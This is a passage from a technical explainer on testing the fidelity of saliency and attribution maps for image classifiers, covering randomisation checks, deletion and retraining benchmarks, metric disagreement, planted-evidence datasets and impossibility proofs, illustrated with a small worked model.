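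Training changes the result somewhat, because early layers learn to respond to edges and other patterns. Plain areas then disappear, and the map recovers only part of the image. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected ones, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Such a map contains information about what the convolutional layers respond to, but very little about why the answer was "dog". In another test, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map barely did.

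Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each layer mixes the relevance it receives, and without negative values this mixing gradually removes the differences between classes. For example, a network might have two units per layer, each passing 70% of its relevance straight down and 30% to the other side. If the explanation for "dog" starts entirely on the left and the one for "cat" entirely on the right, the two become more alike with each layer.

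| Layers passed | "Dog", left : right | "Cat", left : right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 0 | 0 : 100 |
| 1 | 70 : 30 | 30 : 70 |
| 2 | 58 : 42 | 42 : 58 |
| 5 | 50.5 : 49.5 | 49.5 : 50.5 |

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such steps always ends in the same pattern. The last layers can then change only the map's overall strength, and software removes that difference when it rescales the map for display.

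Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen one, using 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Among methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT, which traces how activations differ from those for a reference image, produced different maps for different classes. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when they removed this feature, it failed the test too. The simplest LRP rule is also unaffected, because in ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input. Using that rule for only the last layers of VGG-16 made large areas of the map brighter or darker, but the details within them stayed the same.

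These results matter for a region filter because a map that does not depend on the class would select the same regions for every prediction about an image. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the explanations for "dog" and "bicycle" would then list the same concepts.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the image-recovery proof to positive-only LRP and related methods, with milder assumptions about the random weights. They interpret the resulting maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than the importance of each pixel, which is what most people consult the maps for.

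### Objections to the tests

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should highlight the digit, and a random one may too because there is nothing else to respond to. In that case, the method can't be judged from the similarity of the maps. Many ImageNet photographs also contain a single centred object.

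Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from a picture of everything in the image. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test that combined digits with shapes. But the evidence consists of example maps and compares networks trained for different tasks. Training the whole network can teach its early layers to ignore baboons, and guided backpropagation is known to reflect early layers. The experiments show that the method's maps can depend on training, contrary to what the original tests seemed to show, but not that it can explain two competing classes within one network.

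Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. They started from conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly after randomisation, but clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-rated areas and measured how much the prediction fell. The next section examines tests like this blurring one, which also have problems.

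Noise is one reason for the contradiction. SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together. A map of pure random noise never resembles the previous one, so it gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, and this alone improves their results. A method could rank higher by adding random numbers to its maps.

Randomising from the top also preserves much of the network's behaviour. A lower layer may respond strongly to a face and hardly at all to a lake. Random weights above it can't restore information about the lake, and strong activations still tend to have the larger effect. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if one activation is five times another, the weaker has only about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one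 bypassed layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

The worked model has a similar fixed part, the cap. If randomisation replaced the weights 6 and 2 with 3 and 5 but kept the cap, the gradient map would change from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 5). The two maps are identical after rescaling, and both are correct because slight changes to the head have no effect in either model.

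Results from 2026 show how much depends on the number of randomised layers. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, reports these rank correlations with the original maps for 40 images of apple plants:

| Randomised part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

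*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure. But structure that came only from the image would have survived, and the sharp drop to 0.32 shows that much of the map did not. The map probably depends on what the middle blocks learned to detect and much less on how the classifier turns this into a diagnosis.

Whether a map passes can also depend on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures gave conflicting results for a vision transformer's built-in map after complete randomisation. The cosine similarity of 0.963 suggests a clear failure, while the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. There is also no agreed threshold for passing. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving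 Perception* (2026) accepts a rank correlation of 0.56 after full randomisation as evidence that its map for a steering model depends substantially on the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also vary with how researchers draw the random weights.

Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the tests but would use them only to detect whether randomisation changes a map at all. Passing then shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but not that the attributions are right, since noise passes and so would a correct map with every sign reversed. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with randomised networks for interpretability research in general, but calls correcting the false findings this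 exposes "a low bar".

Failing a randomisation test is more informative if randomisation changed the network's scores, the task offered more than one object to highlight, and several measures agree. A map that fails under these conditions can't support conclusions about what the randomised layers learned. For guided backpropagation, both the mathematical account and the experiments with different classes give good reason not to use it to explain why a network predicted one class rather than another.

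### A shift that leaves every prediction unchanged

Just as some maps stay the same when the model changes, others change when the predictions do not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits stored as values from −1 to 0. The weights w stayed the same, and a change to the constant b in each first-layer unit cancelled the shift m:

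w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every later activation and score is therefore identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should be identical too, which they call input invariance. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation meet this requirement, but gradient times input doesn't. If the gradient is 2, a white pixel has an attribution of 2 and a black one 0. After the shift, the white pixel has 0 and the black one −2, so the relevance has moved from the digit to its background.

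Maps from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also changed, because zero meant black before the shift and white afterwards. A baseline set to the darkest value in the data shifted with the images, so the maps stayed the same. This fix failed when the shift differed from pixel to pixel. A checkerboard shift produced a checkerboard in the maps, and another shift produced a hand-drawn cat. SmoothGrad had the same problem whenever the method it averaged did.

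For integrated gradients, the problem comes from the baseline, not from averaging the slopes. If the baseline shifts by the same amount as the image at every pixel, the differences between the two and the slopes along the path stay the same, so the map does too. A user who compares maps from two systems therefore needs to know how each system stores its pixels and which baseline it uses. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which undoes this particular shift, but they warn that this offers no general guarantee.

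### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and changed the photographs too slightly for a person to notice. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly, and compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Even when the changes were random, at 8 units per pixel value, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. But the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, so sums over regions should be more stable than rankings of single pixels.

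Changes chosen to move the map altered it far more. In a photograph of a lorry, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted the highlighted area to a cloud above the lorry, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". The predicted class never changed in these experiments, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

The number of pixels explains much of the difference between the effects of random and chosen changes. Suppose a weighted sum covers all 150,528 numbers in an image, with weights of equal size whose squares add to 1. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the sum by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 3.9. A deep network computes many such sums, and moving them switches ReLUs on or off, which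 alters the slopes. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the changes that most affect the map are largely different from those that most affect the score, so the label can stay the same.

Models can also be built to show misleading maps, so a reassuring map from a supplier is not proof of a sound model.

### Whether instability is the map's fault

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changes they produced in gradient maps to the network rather than the gradient method. A gradient map shows the slopes at one image, so if a slightly different image has very different slopes, its map should be different too. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) similarly argues that new interpretation methods alone are not enough and that the models themselves must improve.

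The worked model has such a sharp change at its cap. Suppose the grass is fully visible and the head is about half visible:

| Ears | Muzzle | Score | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 7.94 | 6, 6, 2 | 3.00, 2.94, 2 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0, 0, 2 | 3.03, 2.97, 2 |

The score barely changes, but the head goes from being the most important part of the gradient map to having no importance. Both gradient maps are correct, because adding a little more of the head raises the score only in the first picture. The change would mislead someone who wants to know which parts produced the score, whereas integrated gradients gives nearly the same result for both pictures. Whether instability is a fault therefore depends on what the map is meant to show.

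Stability alone doesn't make a map good either. An edge detector gives almost the same output for two nearly identical photographs, and the guided backpropagation map hardly changed when the predicted label for the panda image changed to "busby". A later section covers a proof that robustness can conflict with usefulness for finding changes that alter an outcome.

A region filter could produce different lists of concepts for two photographs that look the same and receive the same label. A user can check for this by adding faint noise to a photograph several times and recording which regions the filter keeps each time. If the selection changes, the list of concepts is too unstable to describe how the model handles that kind of picture. Even if the selection stays the same, the user still has to check that it differs for another class and for a randomised network, because a filter based on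 an edge detector would also pass the noise test.

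## Measuring fidelity by deletion, retraining and planted evidence

A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong regions. Researchers check the regions by removing them and recording how the prediction changes. In the usual test, they remove regions step by step through the map's whole ranking and summarise the result as the area under a curve.

### Deletion and insertion curves

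Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two such curves along with RISE. A deletion curve starts from the full image and removes regions from the highest-ranked to the lowest. A faithful ranking should make the score fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a large area is good.

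The trapezoid rule gives the area. With S(k) as the score after k of n steps,

area = sum over k from 1 to n of [S(k − 1) + S(k)] / 2

Suppose a map ranks the regions of the worked model in the order ears, muzzle, grass. During deletion, the score starts at 8 and is 8, 2 and 0 after each successive step, so the area under the curve is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. During insertion, it starts at 0 and is 6, 6 and 8 after each step, so the area is 3 + 6 + 7 = 16. The ears and muzzle are interchangeable, so three orders cover every case.

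| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, muzzle, grass | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 14 (best) | 0, 6, 6, 8 | 16 |
| Ears, grass, muzzle | 8, 8, 6, 0 | 18 (worst) | 0, 6, 8, 8 | 18 (best) |
| Grass, ears, muzzle | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 16 | 0, 2, 8, 8 | 14 (worst) |

No order of these three regions is best on both measures, and the order with the best insertion area has the worst deletion area. The score drops sharply only once both parts of the head are deleted, so a ranking does well on deletion if it places them consecutively. For insertion, the second part of the head adds nothing once the first is visible, so it should come last. Deletion therefore favours rankings that include all the evidence, even substitutes, while insertion favours rankings that quickly reveal a region sufficient for the prediction.

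Integrated gradients and Shapley values give scores of 3, 3 and 2, so they rank the head first and get the best deletion area. The gradient and occlusion maps give 0, 0 and 2, so they rank the grass first. Their deletion area of 16 equals the average for a random order, and their insertion area is the worst possible. The gradient map correctly describes the effect of slight changes, and the occlusion map correctly describes the effect of removing a single region, but the curves measure the effect of removing or restoring regions cumulatively.

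The curves also don't reflect the size of the attributions. A map with the values 300, 2 and 1 has the same areas under its curves as one with 3, 2 and 1, so neither curve can show whether a method divided the score correctly.

A region filter keeps a fixed set of regions, so it uses only one point on each curve. If it keeps the ears and muzzle, those two regions score 6 on their own and the rest of the photograph scores 2. If it keeps the ears and grass, they score 8 on their own, but the rest still scores 6. Both scores matter when explaining only the concepts in the selected regions, and a good area under the curve does not guarantee that either score is good.

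### Removing pixels and retraining

On real images, each step of these curves is affected by the replacement problem, since the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information needed for classification. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

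Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, builds on this result:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the saliency method.

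Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show the advantage of retraining. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

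They then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs, which took 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random rankings at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was no improvement, even though it averaged 15 maps. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

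Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. All the methods then performed similarly. Networks can learn from a small random sample of pixels, so almost any selection retains enough information, and this version of the test is a poor way to compare methods.

ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one particular map is right. It also tests newly trained networks rather than the one the maps explain. In the husky experiment, for example, a faithful map highlights the snow, but if the snow is removed from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would then score the faithful map poorly.

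Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the same information may exist elsewhere in the image. They expect redundant information to produce a sudden drop in accuracy once enough pixels are removed to eliminate the last copy. In the husky example, though, this drop would come only when the animals were removed too, so the test would still not show that the map was right to highlight the snow.

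### What confounds ROAR and ROAD

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the bird from that shape. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network additional cues. A good map could therefore score badly because its outline is accurate.

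Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD (remove-and-debias) in 2022 to reduce this leak. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes missing pixels harder for the network to detect.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a different problem that affects both tests. Without using a saliency map, they removed either randomly scattered pixels or a single random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, and retrained the network each time.

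| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither selection contains any information about the network, but the rectangle would score far better under ROAR. This is because a network can infer much of what lies under scattered pixels from their neighbours, while a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

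If compact areas have this advantage, blurring a map should improve its result. Song and colleagues applied slight smoothing to maps from several methods and retrained the networks on three datasets. Gaussian smoothing lowered the average accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing likewise brought the InputIBA method level with Grad-CAM, which had been slightly ahead.

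Smoothing cannot have made the maps more informative about the network, because it uses nothing except the map. Song and colleagues state this formally with the data processing inequality:

I(Z; smoothed map | image) ≤ I(Z; map | image)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and Z stands for the network and the saliency method. They also give an extreme example in which an image has two pixels, the first of which determines the label while the second is noise. The original map highlights one or the other, depending on Z. Processing then turns every map into the same one, which ranks the first pixel higher. Removing the top pixel now destroys all information about the label, so ROAR gives a better result than before, even though the map no longer depends on the network.

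This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of their lead may therefore come from removing compact areas. Across the unsmoothed maps that Song and colleagues tested, a measure of the removed area's patchiness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. They recommend reporting this measure alongside the accuracy. Removing random blocks as compact as the map's highlighted areas would also be a fairer control than removing scattered pixels.

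### Metrics that disagree

Retraining takes too much computation for most users, who instead rely on metrics that leave the network unchanged. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether three of these metrics agree. The first removes pixels in order from most to least relevant and records the average drop in probability, which should be large. The second starts with the least relevant pixels, so the drop should be small. The third removes pixels individually and correlates the drops with the attributions.

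The first metric is closely related to the deletion curve. The second produces the same images as an insertion curve, in reverse order, if both use the same replacement. All three can be applied to the worked model, where the third compares a map with the drops from single removals, which are the occlusion values of 0, 0 and 2.

| Map (ears, muzzle, grass) | Deletion area | Insertion area | Correlation with single removals |
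|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 (integrated gradients) | **14** | 16 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 2 (gradient) | 16 | 14 | **1** |
| 3, 1, 2 (ears, then grass) | 18 | **18** | 0 |

A different method scores best on each metric (shown in bold), even though the formula is known and nothing here is random. Integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion area and the worst possible correlation. Metrics can therefore disagree even when there is no noise and the replacement is suitable, because they correspond to different meanings of importance.

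Tomsett and colleagues found similar conflicts on real images. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP if they used random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best, and gradient times input scored worst.

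They suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The edges partly survive such a replacement, which hurts these maps when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Second, for maps with negative attributions, removing supposed evidence against the class could hardly raise the network's confidence, which was already above 99% on 59% of the images.

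A method's average result was also a poor guide to its result on an individual image. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranked the methods across images. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had inflated the agreement.

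For each method, they also checked whether the metrics favoured the same images. The first two metrics correlated positively for all methods, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. But a good map should score high on the first and low on the second, so a positive correlation means the metrics tend to contradict each other. Some predictions are probably easy to change whichever pixels are removed first, which would raise both scores regardless of the map.

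The study covers one small network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a general result. They advise users to repeat these checks on their own model and data, and to use several metrics.

### The replacement in a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the choice of replacement for removed patches can matter in a medical setting. The study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It computed maps for a vision transformer on 116 test scans and removed patches from the highest-ranked down, in steps of 5%. The replacements were black and white patches, whose values were far outside the normal range of the scans, and patches set to the lowest intensity in each scan. The study also tested attention masking, which leaves the patch unreplaced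 and blocks the other patches from attending to it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

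With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beats a random ranking, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats it by 0.176. Most of this difference comes from the random ranking, whose score changes a great deal between the two methods while Grad-CAM's changes little. Black patches seem to disrupt the network wherever they are, so even a random order quickly destroys the prediction, and a good map can do little better.

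*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* treats attention masking as the most principled replacement because it removes the patch from the computation. The larger gaps make it easier to tell rankings apart, but they don't prove that the resulting order of methods is correct. Attention masking is available only for transformers.

When the study averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, ignoring signs, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from information about the particular class. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so comparing Grad-CAM directly with them would confuse this advantage with the quality of the method.

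The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the test, since a map should show what the network uses even when the network is wrong, but the methods may rank differently with a stronger classifier.

### Controls that never consult the detector

A random ranking is a weak control. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre may beat a random ranking without using the model at all. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, therefore used three controls that don't use the detector: random values, a centred blob and an edge map. Their detectors flag AI-generated images among customers' review photographs on an online marketplace, where someone could use a fake picture of a damaged product to get a refund.

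They compared maps from fifteen saliency methods, plus the centre and edge controls, with the random map. For each map, they blurred the highest-ranked areas first and measured the average drop in the detector's score. The table shows how much larger this drop was than for the random map, on 200 photographs with a local AI edit and 60 entirely AI-generated images. Bold marks a difference whose 95% interval excludes zero.

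| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | **+0.177** | **+0.106** |
| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** |
| Integrated gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | **−0.042** |
| Centre control | +0.037 | **−0.058** |
| Edge control | +0.015 | −0.037 |

Twelve of the seventeen maps beat the random map on the edited photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. Grad-CAM and two related methods were the only saliency methods that failed on the edited photographs, and they showed no advantage on the generated ones either.

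With an earlier detector, no map had a measurable advantage. That detector relied on traces of file compression and classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that its output was almost constant, which left little for a map to explain. The same method can therefore pass with one detector and fail with another, so a failure doesn't prove that the method is useless.

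Grad-CAM was among the best methods for the breast scans but no better than random here, although both studies used vision transformers. A lesion is usually compact, while a generator can leave subtle texture across the whole picture, which a coarse map may capture poorly. But the studies also used different networks and removed patches differently, so it isn't possible to single out one cause.

Occlusion and the main test both used blur, which may have favoured occlusion. When Kuturin and colleagues also tried the average colour on the earlier detector, the advantage of their own superpixel methods changed sign. They did not repeat this check on the later detector, so the figures in the table hold only for blur.

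They also measured how well the maps located the edits, and this had little relation to the effect on the score. Occlusion scored 0.256 for overlap with the edited area, while the centred blob, which had failed the deletion test, scored 0.462. One of their own methods passed the deletion test on both sets of photographs but located the edits less well than the random map.

### When localisation improves and fidelity doesn't

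Localisation and fidelity can also diverge when researchers train a network to produce better-looking maps. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another with an extra objective that required the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image to match the original image's map, flipped or cropped in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either network.

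| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of the map lies inside the tumour. Both localisation measures and the insertion score improved, but the deletion score got worse. Both networks scored 0.57 on a third fidelity test, which removed superpixels instead of pixels.

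The change in deletion is smaller than the standard deviation between groups of patients (0.07), so it is weak evidence that fidelity fell. For one tumour type, meningioma, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while insertion got worse. The result does support Akter and colleagues' narrower conclusion that better localisation is no evidence of better fidelity.

The comparison also involves two different networks. If one loses confidence more slowly under any kind of removal, its deletion area will be larger even if its maps are just as good. Testing a random ranking on each network would show how much of the difference comes from the networks rather than the maps.

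A map that covers more of the tumour could be less faithful on this dataset, because earlier work showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in less than 13% of cases. The maps may have missed the evidence the networks used, or they may have correctly marked evidence outside the tumour.

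### Larger models and localisation

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks, which can learn more meaningful features, have maps that fit objects better. It compared 11 networks from three families, with between 7 and 303 million parameters, and made maps with five methods. The images were chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and photographs of pets, all with marked areas.

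Of 90 statistical tests of the effect of network size, 48 found no significant difference. The largest network in its family did best in only 11, and a smaller network matched or beat it in the other 31. Even the significant differences were mostly small. Pretraining on other images didn't help consistently either. Pretrained networks did better in 15 of 60 tests and worse or no better in 15 others.

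These results are better evidence about models of the sizes tested than about much larger ones. Scores on one of the two measures also differed little between networks. This measure checks whether positive attributions fall inside the marked area and negative ones outside it. For most methods, it stayed very close to 0.5, the value expected by chance.

The other measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the marked area contains and gives the proportion that fall inside it. A random ranking would score the area's share of the image, about 0.30 for the pets and 0.014 for the collapsed lungs. Grad-CAM had the best pet result, 0.458. Results on the lung images ranged from 0.009 to 0.033, although most of the networks classified those images fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have used evidence outside the marked areas, but note that with such small areas, slight errors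 in position can greatly lower the score. As with the brain tumours, the marked areas can't show which explanation is right.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance what a network has to use. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, created black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labeled the images by a fixed rule and trained a network on them. To confirm that the network's predictions followed the rule, they tested it on new images that differed in only one object.

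Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The other five combine objects. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Another depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't, much as a network might use a second cue only in certain scenes.

Kim and colleagues scored ten saliency methods by how much the highlighted pixels overlapped with the objects that mattered, dividing the shared area by the total area the two covered. They counted a score above 0.5 as correct, a threshold they consider lenient. For the single-object rules, most methods did reasonably well on average but failed in some cases, and they did worse when the image contained more irrelevant objects. For the combined rules, no method reached 0.5 on average. The methods often highlighted objects that played no part in the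 decision, and maps for different rules looked much the same, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the map.

This is stronger evidence against a method than a poor result on tumour outlines, because the network's reliance on the planted objects has been checked. But the check shows only which objects affect the prediction, not which of their pixels the network uses. A network might recognise the large box, which measures 10 by 10 pixels, by its 36-pixel border. A map that correctly highlighted only the border would then have an overlap of 0.36 and count as wrong. A map also cannot highlight a missing object, so it cannot show the reason for the prediction when the label is 0 because one of two boxes is absent.

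FunnyBirds, a benchmark that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, comes closer to measuring the importance of parts. Its images are computer-generated cartoon birds assembled from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, showing the background behind it, so researchers can measure the beak's effect on the score without covering it with a grey patch. Removing one part at a time still misses parts that can substitute for each other, as with the ears and muzzle, but the software can also remove several parts together.

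A method that succeeds on such images may still fail on photographs. A planted rule is clear-cut and involves a few separate objects, whereas a network trained on photographs can combine many overlapping cues, including textures that have no outline. Black backgrounds also make the task easier for methods that automatically leave them blank, such as integrated gradients with a black baseline.

Failures are more likely to carry over. Kim and colleagues obtained similar results with two larger networks, and the worst results got worse when they replaced the black backgrounds with natural ones. If a method can't identify two white boxes on a black background, there is little reason to trust it with a photograph where several parts of the scene jointly determine the prediction.

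## Proofs that some attribution maps cannot answer some questions

When an attribution method fails a fidelity test, a better method might still pass. For some questions, a proof can rule this out for every method with certain properties, including methods not yet invented. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a result for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. If the model may come from a moderately rich class, a user who relies on these methods to infer how the model behaves near the input can do no better than random guessing in some cases.

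### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Take a model with a single input x, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Here are three possible models:

| Score | At the baseline | At the image | Attribution | Slope at the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, which is 1 in every row. A user can't tell from this number whether slightly reducing x would lower the score, barely affect it or raise it. Any method that satisfies completeness, however sophisticated, would give the same number.

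With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the proof also needs linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, linearity lets each function be explained on its own, and completeness then fixes every attribution:

score = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

attribution(i) = fᵢ(image) − fᵢ(baseline)

In the worked model, the grass term 2 · grass could be replaced with 2 · (2 · grass − grass²) or 2 · (3 · grass − 2 · grass²) without changing the integrated gradients or Shapley values, which would stay at 3 for the ears, 3 for the muzzle and 2 for the grass. But if 10% of the grass were hidden, the score would be 7.80 with the original term, 7.98 with the first replacement and 8.16 with the second.

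The premise about the model class rules out cases where the model is known to be linear. The class has to contain functions that behave one way near the image and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks do this easily. For example, a grass term of about 2.44 · grass − 4.44 · ReLU(grass − 0.9) needs only one ReLU. It rises to 2.2 when the grass is 90% visible and then falls to 2 when the grass is fully visible, so the attribution is still 2 although the slope at the image is −2. The baseline also has to lie outside the range the user is asking about, or the function would have no room to bend.

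### What "no better than guessing" means

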